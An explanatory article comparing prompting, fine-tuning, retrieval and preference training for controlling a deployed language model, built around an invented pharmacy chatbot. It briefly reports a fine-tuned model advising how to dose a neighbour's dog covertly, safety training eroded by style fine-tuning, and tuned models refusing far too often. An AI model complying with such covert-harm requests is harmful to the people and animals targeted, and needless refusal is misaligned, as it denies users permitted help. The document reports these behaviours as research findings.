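# Fine-tuning, retrieval and preference training: choosing how to control a deployed language model

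## What each method changes in a deployed model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A fairly small number of developers train such models, and many more organisations deploy them to their customers or staff. The deploying organisation, usually called the operator, nearly always wants to change the model's behaviour somewhat, and it has three main ways to do so. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on example answers. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a store of documents for each question and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Preference training trains the model on judgements about which answers are better.

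The choice depends partly on cost and convenience, but it also affects AI safety, because developers use SFT and preference training to make models decline harmful requests and act well. In *Large Language Models*, Türkoğlu (2026) defines alignment as shaping a model's behaviour to match stated human goals and constraints. Training a model to imitate many examples of good conduct has not been a reliable way to achieve this on its own, partly because of how the methods work.

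### Tokens, weights and the prompt

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Apart from chance, the result of that pick depends on the model's weights and its prompt. The weights are the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, that training changes and that stay fixed in use. The prompt is all the text in front of the model at that moment: the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the operator's software has added. An operator can also put filters around a model, but it can change the model's own answers only through the weights or the prompt. SFT and preference training change the weights, while RAG changes the prompt.

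### What the operator starts from

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model adjusts its weights to better predict each next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on later stages of training, notes that a base model continues a text where a user would expect it to answer. Asked for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, it may well produce four more questions of the same kind, since lists of questions are common on the web. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

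Developers close the gap with post-training. They usually start with SFT on instructions paired with good responses, then do preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer matches or code passes its tests. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) documents the same three phases for an open model. These phases take little computation compared with pretraining. According to figures Türkoğlu collects, pretraining the largest models of Ouyang and colleagues took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), while SFT took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning stage took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining total. A small amount of training can change conduct a great deal, which helps operators with modest budgets but also calls for care.

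An operator therefore almost always starts from a model that already answers questions and has a tone of voice. The model also has safety training, in which the developer used SFT, preference training or both to make it decline certain requests.

### The system prompt as the baseline

Suppose that a pharmacy chain wants to put a model behind the chat window on its website. The chain is invented, but its requirements are ordinary ones:

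- Every answer must follow a fixed four-part form: a direct reply, the supporting passage, the source with its date, and a line on when to speak to a pharmacist.
- Anything the assistant states about a medicine or about availability must come from the current patient leaflet or the current stock list, quoted with its source.
- The assistant must refuse to advise anyone to exceed a stated dose, and must hand such a conversation over to a pharmacist.

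The simplest option for the chain is to write these requirements into a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. This doesn't change the model's weights. It takes effect immediately, and the chain can rewrite the prompt the same afternoon if it works badly. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy*, a guide for operators, recommends starting with prompting and describes it as often the only method needed for summarising, translating and writing code. It also recommends collecting 20 or more questions with known correct answers at this stage, so that operators can compare any more elaborate method with the prompt alone.

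Model developers also use the system prompt for quick fixes. Anthropic reported that safety tests of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models showed some regressions in replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It addressed them largely by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and left fixing them in training to future releases.

How much the other methods add over a good prompt depends on the task. In one example, OpenAI tested GPT-4, an old model now, on correcting errors in Icelandic sentences, and scored the output out of 100 by how closely it overlapped with a reference correction. GPT-4 scored 62 with instructions alone, 70 with three worked examples in the prompt, and 87 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Adding retrieved examples to the fine-tuned model lowered the score by four points. This is one task and a rather crude measure, so the size of the gaps should not carry much weight.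 The pattern is still plausible, because the model already knew enough Icelandic but applied it inconsistently, a problem that more training examples could fix better than retrieved text.

A system prompt has limits that rewording cannot remove. Every conversation includes the whole prompt, and the operator pays for those tokens each time. A chain with thousands of leaflets cannot sensibly paste them all in, and according to the same guide, models can miss information in very long prompts. The developer also sets some rules that an operator cannot change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for model behaviour, assigns each rule and instruction a level of authority. Most of the rules are defaults that an operator or user may alter, but a small set of hard rules applies whatever the system prompt contains.

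### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on a small set of chosen examples. Each example pairs a prompt with the answer the operator wants. For the pharmacy, these might be a few hundred customer questions, each with a reply a pharmacist has written in the four-part form.

Training needs a number to reduce, called the loss. With the notation lightly adapted from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, and the sign reversed so that lower is better, the SFT loss is

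$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the example answer to it, which has $|y|$ tokens. The token in position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the answer's tokens before it. The model with weights $\theta$ gives each token the probability $P_\theta$. The loss is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The training software calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this over the examples.

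The loss is summed only over answers that someone chose as good, so it provides no information about bad ones. It also weights every token equally, so a wrong digit in a dose gets no more weight than a misplaced comma, even though the digit could be dangerous and the comma is trivial.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), described by Hu and colleagues, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources. It freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Subtracting $BA$ restores the original model.

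### Retrieval-augmented generation

RAG leaves the model's weights alone and changes the text the model is given. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They trained the search component and the answering model together, but Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) note in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* that later work got good results with ready-made components and no training.

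1. **Splitting.** Software cuts the documents into short passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into pieces of 100 words, 21 million of them; the pharmacy might cut each leaflet at its section headings.
2. **Indexing.** An embedding model, a separate network, turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The store keeps each vector with its text and, if the operator wants citations, with the document's name and date.
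3. **Search.** When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The software multiplies this with each stored vector, number by number, and adds up the products (the dot product). It keeps the $k$ passages with the highest totals. Lewis and colleagues used 5 or 10 during training.
4. **Assembly.** The software joins the operator's instruction, the passages and the customer's question into one prompt.
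5. **Answering.** The model generates its answer token by token from that prompt, exactly as it would from any other.

Nothing in the last step forces the model to use the passages, which only make some next tokens more probable. A RAG system can therefore fail in two places, as OpenAI points out. The search may return the wrong passages or too many irrelevant ones alongside the right one, and the model may misuse the right passage even when it is in the prompt.

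Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing a retrieval system's documents would update its answers. They listed 82 positions of world leadership that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and built an index from Wikipedia as it stood at each date. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% in one direction and 4% in the other. Replacing the documents was enough to bring the answers up to date, with no change to the model's weights. A pharmacy needs this kind of update when a manufacturer revises a leaflet.

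### Preference training: RLHF and DPO

Preference training starts from comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, so the training data includes rejected answers, which SFT data lacks. For example, a customer might ask whether they can take two extra tablets because the pain is still bad. The preferred answer might decline and offer to connect the customer with a pharmacist, while the rejected one approves the extra tablets.

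Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train the model in two stages, usually after a first round of SFT. In the first stage, the developer trains a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. This training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule for paired comparisons in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is even. If they differ by 1, people prefer the answer with the higher reward about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the second stage, reinforcement learning.

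In the second stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

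The first term is the average reward. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ that the model generates, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model, which has its own weights $\phi$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to the whole answer $y$. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy made before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reward.

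The penalty is used because the reward model only estimates what people prefer. It was trained on answers like those the starting model wrote, and it is accurate only for similar answers. Without the penalty, training could lead the language model to produce strange answers that score well but that no person would like. The penalty also helps keep the model from producing only a single high-scoring reply.

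RLHF is laborious, since it involves a second network and a great deal of text generation during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of both. Rafailov and colleagues began from the fact that the RLHF goal has an exact solution: for any reward $r$, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving this for the reward gives

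$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is that best model and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry rule needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains contains no separate reward model, and it yields a loss for the language model directly:

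$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)\big]$$

with

$$g_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

$$g_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

Each example in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ now consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ ("winner") and a rejected answer $y_l$ ("loser"). The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number $g_w$ measures how much more probable the preferred answer is under the model being trained than under the frozen copy, and $g_l$ measures the same for the rejected answer. The two models are identical at the start of training, so both numbers are zero and every pair has a loss of about 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference $g_w - g_l$ and falls as that difference grows. It can therefore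 fall even while both answers become less likely, provided that $g_l$ falls further than $g_w$.

$\beta$ still controls drift in DPO, though less visibly. To reach a reward difference of 1, the gap between $g_w$ and $g_l$ must be 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 2 when $\beta$ is 0.5. With a higher $\beta$, training can therefore reach the same reward difference with a smaller change from the starting model. OpenAI's DPO service lets operators set $\beta$ between 0 and 2, and its guide, *Direct preference optimization*, describes high values as favouring the model's previous behaviour. The guide also recommends running SFT on some of the preferred answers first, so in practice the two methods are often used together.

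### Where the change sits

| Method | Where the change sits | How the operator updates it | How the operator removes it | Can a reader trace an answer to a source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | In the prompt of every conversation | Edits the text | Deletes the text | Only to material in the instructions themselves |
| SFT | In the weights, or in a LoRA add-on | Runs training again with new examples | Goes back to the earlier weights, or subtracts the add-on | No |
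| RAG | In the document store, and from there in the prompt | Replaces the document and indexes it again | Deletes the document from the index | Yes, to the retrieved passages, if someone checks the answer against them |
| Preference training | In the weights, or in a LoRA add-on | Runs training again with new comparisons | Goes back to the earlier weights, or subtracts the add-on | No |

OpenAI compares training to months of attending class before an exam, and retrieval to having the textbook on the desk during it. The comparison also suggests why corrections are much easier with retrieval. An operator can edit a retrieved document, much as a publisher can replace a page of a textbook. But no single weight holds the dose of ibuprofen, so an operator that has trained a wrong dose into a model cannot look up where it is stored. The operator can discard the whole training run, or train again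 and hope that the new examples override the old ones.

Changing the weights can also affect everything else the model has learned, including its safety training, because it is all stored in the same weights. This is true even with LoRA, which leaves the original weights intact on disk, because the deployed model computes with the sum of the old weights and the new ones. OpenAI tests each model that a customer fine-tunes on its service across 13 categories of harmful content and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. This precaution would make little sense if fine-tuning changed only what the customer intended.

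A trained change may not last, because a fine-tuned model on a developer's platform depends on the model underneath. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its schedule of retirements, lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The company is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Operators can still train open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes one hosted service for this, which gives the customer the finished weights as a file. A document store or a system prompt is much easier to move to a new model, although the operator would be wise to rerun its test questions.

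Traceability is RAG's clearest advantage, but it is incomplete. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. Those answers must have drawn on the model's weights. This is useful in a quiz, but in a pharmacy it means that an answer can appear beside a citation without having come from it. SFT is worse for traceability because it can teach a model to end every reply with a source line, and without retrieval the model generates that line from the same weights as the rest of the reply.

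This suggests an obvious way to divide the pharmacy's needs among the three methods. SFT would teach the four-part form, since OpenAI recommends fine-tuning for faulty formatting and inconsistent behaviour. RAG would supply the leaflets and the stock list, since the same guide recommends it where knowledge is missing, out of date or private to the operator. Ovadia and colleagues support using RAG for knowledge, observing that SFT on instructions does not necessarily teach a model new knowledge and that preference training is mainly about the quality and behaviour of responses. Preference training would teach the refusal to advise a higher dose, because the chain can supply pairs of answers in which the one that sounds helpful is wrong.

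The last of these, using preference training for refusals, is the least certain. OpenAI lists summaries and the tone of chat messages as the best uses of DPO, but doesn't list refusals. The model's existing safety training may already cover some questions about overdoses, but a customer who asks about taking two more tablets for a headache doesn't much resemble the flagrant cases developers prepare for. The three requirements can also affect one another, although the assignment treats them as separable. The examples that teach the four-part form change the same weights that refusals depend on, and a retrieved leaflet sits in the same prompt as the instruction to refuse.

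## Fine-tuning for style and format: OpenAI's customisation service

The pharmacy's four-part reply is a format, and fine-tuning is best at teaching format. OpenAI has sold fine-tuning as a service in which a customer uploads a file of example conversations and gets back a private version of a GPT model that writes like the examples. OpenAI is now closing the service because, it says, newer models follow written instructions about format well enough without training. A pretrained model can already write in almost any style, so it needs very little information to settle on one. This probably explains both why format is easy to train and why a written instruction can be enough.

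### What goes into a training file

The file is plain text, with one example conversation on each line. A line might contain the system prompt, a customer's question and the reply the operator wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the guide to the service, requires at least 10 lines and reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples. OpenAI advises operators to begin with 50 carefully written examples and, if those make no difference, to rethink the task or the prompt before writing more. The operator also keeps some examples out of the file for testing.

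The training software goes through the whole file several times, and each pass is called an epoch. OpenAI keeps a copy of the model from each of the last three epochs, because a model may improve at first and then start to memorise the examples. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, tasks with one right output, such as labelling messages, more often need an extra epoch or two. If a model's replies become too alike, the remedy is to train for fewer epochs.

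The same guide includes training data for Marv, an invented chatbot that is factual but sarcastic. In one example, a user asks how far away the Moon is, and Marv gives the figure, 384,400 kilometres. The user asks for more sarcasm, and Marv repeats the figure and adds that a few kilometres either way hardly matter. Each reply has a weight of 0 or 1, and the software trains only on those weighted 1, which here are the sarcastic ones. The model could almost certainly give the distance before fine-tuning, so it only has to learn the sarcastic tone from the example.

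Many of the faults OpenAI warns about come from unintended patterns in the examples. If 60% of the replies in the file decline to answer, when only 5% should in practice, the tuned model will decline far too often. If a reply contains a compliment with no basis in the earlier conversation, the model may learn to make things up. If the people writing the examples agree with one another only 70% of the time, the model is unlikely to do better. The pharmacy could easily make the first mistake. Its staff would naturally write examples for the hard conversations, which end with a pharmacist taking over, and the tuned model might then hand over customers who only wanted to know the opening hours.

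### Why style takes so few examples

The SFT loss adds up over every token of every example answer, so whatever recurs in all the answers has the most influence. Suppose the pharmacy trains on 300 replies for three epochs. The model then trains 900 times on the line about when to speak to a pharmacist, and perhaps three times on the maximum dose of a particular drug. The line is also easier to learn, because pretraining included many documents with fixed headings and the model only needs to learn to use one here.

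Measurements inside models fit this account. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews earlier work in which SFT mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic tokens and left the representation of meaning unchanged. It also cites work that traced instruction-following mainly to the final layers, which perform the last steps of computation before the model picks a token.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of this idea. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The questions varied widely, but the answers kept to the tone of a helpful assistant.

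Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer, or saw no clear difference, in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model trained with RLHF. GPT-4 won the other 57% of its comparisons outright, but LIMA's result is still remarkable for a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples.

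Zhou and colleagues drew from it the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. "Alignment" here has a much narrower meaning than getting a model to act well.

The researchers' smaller experiments are the most useful to an operator. LIMA at first did poorly on requests for a particular structure, such as a summary in bullet points. After the researchers added six training examples with formatting constraints, it could write a marketing plan under five prescribed headings, although the training data contained no marketing plans. They had also trained LIMA only on single exchanges, and 15 of its 42 replies in longer conversations failed. After they added 30 example dialogues, 1 of 46 replies failed.

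Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data, and its helpfulness scores did not improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave those scores on a six-point scale whose top mark called for headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so they partly measured formatting, which the model had presumably learned early on. OpenAI tells its customers to expect a similar gain each time they double their data. Both statements could well be true, since an operator's own task has awkward cases that a general helpfulness score would miss.

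The hypothesis looks weakest on safety. LIMA's training data included 13 examples of declining a harmful request in part or in full. On 30 sensitive test prompts it responded safely to 80%, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit. One user described a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would look natural. LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. The request is worded much like an ordinary question about pets, and 13 examples are evidently not enough to train a model to recognise the intent behind it.

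### Copying the manner without the knowledge

If SFT mainly teaches style, a weak model trained on a strong model's answers should sound better than it is. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). At the time, several groups were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announcing near parity with it. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights in the same way, using up to 150 million tokens of conversations that people had shared online.

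About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, which the researchers say surprised them. The researchers then ran standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and the models trained on broad conversations had not improved on any of them.

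| | LLaMA 13B before training | After broad imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Score on Natural Questions (short factual questions) | 20 | 15 | 31 |

The first two figures in the ChatGPT column compare two of ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt, so they are about as high as an imitation model could be expected to score. Tone took the least training, reaching 99% with the first 20 million tokens. In one example, about machine learning, the imitation model reproduced ChatGPT's layout of overview, list and summary, but the content was wrong throughout.

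Some of the fall from 20 to 15 may reflect wordier answers rather than lost knowledge, because the scoring required an exact match with a reference answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a clash between conversational training data and tests of this kind. The lack of any gain across the other tests is better evidence for their conclusion.

Narrow imitation worked much better. The same 13-billion-weight model, trained on ChatGPT's answers to 6,000 machine-written questions in the style of Natural Questions, scored 27, closing most of the gap to ChatGPT's 31. How far such training can add new facts to a model is a separate question. The imitation models also produced less toxic text than the original models because they had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. Training on good answers therefore carries over some good behaviour, at least where a familiar kind of refusal is needed.

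Crowd workers who lacked the expertise or time to check answers gave credit for confidence and neat structure, and GPT-4 tended to do the same when it acted as the judge. An operator that evaluates a fine-tuned model by asking colleagues whether its answers look good will therefore mostly be testing style.

### What later work did to the hypothesis

Critics have mainly attacked the claim that capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared copies of one base model, each fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. One copy was trained on the LIMA examples and the others on a specific task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The task-specific copies did far better on their tasks than the LIMA copy. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the gap between a base model and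 a chat model comes from a small set of stylistic tokens, but presents evidence that reasoning ability may not be so superficial.

Part of the trouble is that nobody had said what "superficial" meant. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition. They measure the complexity of a task, for a given model, by the length of the shortest program that uses the model to perform the task well enough:

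$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the score to reach and $\theta$ is the model's weights. $P_\theta$ is a program with access to those weights, and $\text{len}(P)$ is its length in bits. The program may contain compressed training examples, a small LoRA-style add-on or a prompt, so all three can be compared by length. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the published figures are the lengths of the shortest programs the researchers found.

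For some of the tasks tested, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong performance. Base models could reach the same performance but often needed megabytes or gigabytes, far more than models that had already been through post-training. This seems to be the best current statement of what LIMA got right. Operators start from post-trained models, so if the remaining change is small enough, a prompt may be able to specify it.

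### The alternatives: examples in the prompt and constrained decoding

Instead of fine-tuning, an operator can put a few worked examples in the system prompt. In OpenAI's Icelandic test, this achieved about a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. But the operator pays for those examples in every conversation. If the pharmacy's examples come to 1,500 tokens and it has 20,000 conversations a day, it pays for an extra 30 million tokens daily. Fine-tuning can use many more examples than fit in a prompt, and the operator doesn't pay for them again with every question. However, OpenAI recommends repeating the full instructions in every training example, particularly with fewer than 100 examples, which reduces the saving. An operator that leaves the instructions out to save tokens may need more examples to get the same result.

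Fine-tuning a model on one style can also make it worse at others and easier to misuse. In *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025), researchers tuned a Llama model on instructions in one style and found that it followed requests in that style better but generally followed those in other styles less well. It also became more likely to comply with harmful requests written in the style it was tuned on. This is part of a wider problem in which fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training.

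Where software has to read the output, a technique called constrained decoding is better than either. Programs commonly exchange data as JSON, a text format made of named fields, and a schema states which fields must appear and what kind of value each may hold. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how the company enforces one:

1. Software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output.
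2. Before each new token, it works out from the text so far which tokens the grammar allows next.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, and the model's pick comes from those that remain.

A curly bracket, for instance, is valid at the start of the output but not halfway through a field's name. On OpenAI's test of complicated schemas, a GPT-4 model from 2023 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A GPT-4o model that OpenAI trained specifically to understand schemas reached 93%, and 100% with constrained decoding. For a system with 20,000 requests a day, a 7% failure rate would mean 1,400 outputs that the next program can't read.

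The guarantee has exceptions. The model may refuse an unsafe request, returning a refusal instead of the structured output, and an output that reaches the length limit may be cut off. More importantly, the schema controls only the form of the output. The pharmacy could require four fields and be sure of getting them, but the supporting passage might be a sentence that appears in no leaflet. A strict schema could even encourage this, since the model has to put something in a required field. It would be better for the pharmacy to let the source field be empty.

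The division is similar for labels. A schema can limit a model to "refund", "delivery" and "complaint", but it can't make the model choose the right one for an angry message about a late parcel. Training on a few hundred labelled messages can help the model choose correctly. A schema also can't specify a warm tone. Since constrained decoding works on fine-tuned models too, an operator can use training for the choice of words and labels, and constrained decoding for the syntax.

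### The wind-down

OpenAI closed training to newcomers in May 2026 and, on 2 July, to organisations that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days, before ending all new training jobs on 6 January 2027.

Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, along with their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains one of these on the last permitted day can use it for eight days. OpenAI had already set 23 October 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano. These two dates cover every model listed in *Fine-tuning best practices*. OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on 14 October, giving three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI says some customers may be able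 to keep a model running by arranging dedicated capacity.

A customer can't move a tuned model's training to a newer base, because the training only works with the weights it started from. A LoRA add-on, for example, is a set of corrections to the weights of one network, and it wouldn't correct a different network. The customer keeps the training file and test questions but has to pay for the training again on the new base.

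OpenAI explained the shutdown in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats", that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it therefore sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. A year earlier, it had compared a plain GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

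The claim about formats is believable. Scores on schemas rose from under 40% to 93% between two models released about a year apart, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues give a reason to expect post-trained models to need little further adjustment. The claim about demand is harder to judge. OpenAI's list includes only models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, so a customer in 2026 had to choose between tuning an old model and prompting a much better new one, which may explain some of the decline in use.

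Some customers say prompting is not enough. In a forum thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who creates characters with a tuned GPT-4.1 wrote that a prompt and RAG could not keep a personality consistent. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) argues more broadly that large developers now train their models to suit their own harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), which makes the models less adaptable to anyone else's. If that is right, some operators will need access to the weights more than before.

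### Where fine-tuning still pays

Sawers reported that, as of May 2026, Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini through its Vertex AI platform, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Operators can also train open-weight models with LoRA. They then hold both the base model and the add-on as files, so no supplier can withdraw the fine-tuned model.

The best case for fine-tuning is a narrow task, repeated very often, on a small model. OpenAI describes the usual procedure, called distillation, in which the operator refines a prompt for a large model until the answers pass the operator's tests, collects many of those answers, and trains a small, cheap model on them. This is the kind of narrow imitation that worked for Gudibande and colleagues, and the operator can check the small model against the large one before switching over. Extracting the ingredients from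 thousands of recipes, an example in OpenAI's *How to fine-tune chat models*, is a good candidate. General conversation with the public is a poor one, because the small model will sound as confident as the large one on every subject but will match its accuracy only on subjects that the examples cover well.

A few technology companies, such as Cursor and Cognition, train models continuously with specialist teams and their own computing clusters, according to Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, whom Sawers quotes. Voss says nearly everyone else has moved to improving the prompts, tools and tests around a model. A pharmacy chain belongs in this second group. It can get its four parts from a schema and most of its tone from a prompt. It would have reason to train a small model only if those prompt tokens came to cost more than writing the examples, running the training and testing the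 result for safety.

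## Putting new facts into the weights: experiments on recall

A pharmacy could try to teach a model its leaflets the way it teaches a format, by training on them. It would then have no search to go wrong and no retrieved passages to pay for in every prompt, and the model might connect facts from different leaflets. Several research groups have tried this with facts that could not have been in their models' earlier training data. The early attempts mostly went badly. Recent ones match retrieval on some tests, but only after a lot of preparation.

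### Training on articles about recent events

Ovadia and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles on events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the training data of their three models ended. They used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions from the articles. They then trained one copy of each model on the plain text of the articles, with no example answers, a method called continued pretraining. They left the weights of another copy unchanged and gave it passages from a search.

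Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, answered 48% of the questions correctly without help, 50% after training on the articles and 88% with retrieval. Llama 2 7B fell from 35% to 22% after training, below the 25% expected from guessing. Training on ten paraphrases of each passage helped all three models, but Mistral still reached only 59%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases.

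The test suited retrieval because each question came from a single passage in the document store. The gap between retrieval and training was much smaller on subjects partly covered in pretraining, such as anatomy and astronomy, but retrieval still beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons.

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether retrieval does worse when a question needs several facts at once. The study used more than 10,000 such questions about events of 2024, again on models with about 7 billion weights. It compared continued pretraining and retrieval with a third method, SFT on questions and answers about the same events.

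| Mistral 7B, questions with four options | 2023 events, Ovadia and colleagues | 2024 events, Yang, Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 28% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 50% | 32% |
| Continued pretraining on paraphrases | 59% | not tested |
| Retrieval | 88% | 65% |
| SFT on questions and answers | not tested | 81% |

The comparison behind the 81% was uneven, which weakens it as evidence for SFT. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same short passages about the events, so the two sets probably overlap a good deal. The SFT models also had a classification head, an added layer that only picks one of the options, so they did not have to write an answer. Models given the same kind of training scored between 78% and 87% on general science questions, where they had much less new information to learn. This suggests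 that a good part of the gain came from practice at the type of question.

### Answers that depend on the wording

A better test of SFT is to train a model on a fact and then ask about it in a different way. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) did this in *FineTuneBench*, using OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services. They trained five models for up to 30 epochs on questions and answers about recent news, invented people, and changes to medical guidelines and to a code library.

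The three OpenAI models learned to reproduce nearly all the trained answers about news and invented people. On reworded questions, their average accuracy was 73% for news and 48% for invented people. They did worse on facts that replaced older ones, applying a new medical guideline correctly to 40% of the patients described to them and using a renamed function correctly in 10% of coding questions. Google's two Gemini models barely learned even the trained answers. Wu and colleagues suspect that the service's training was too weak to override the models' earlier training to decline questions about unfamiliar names.

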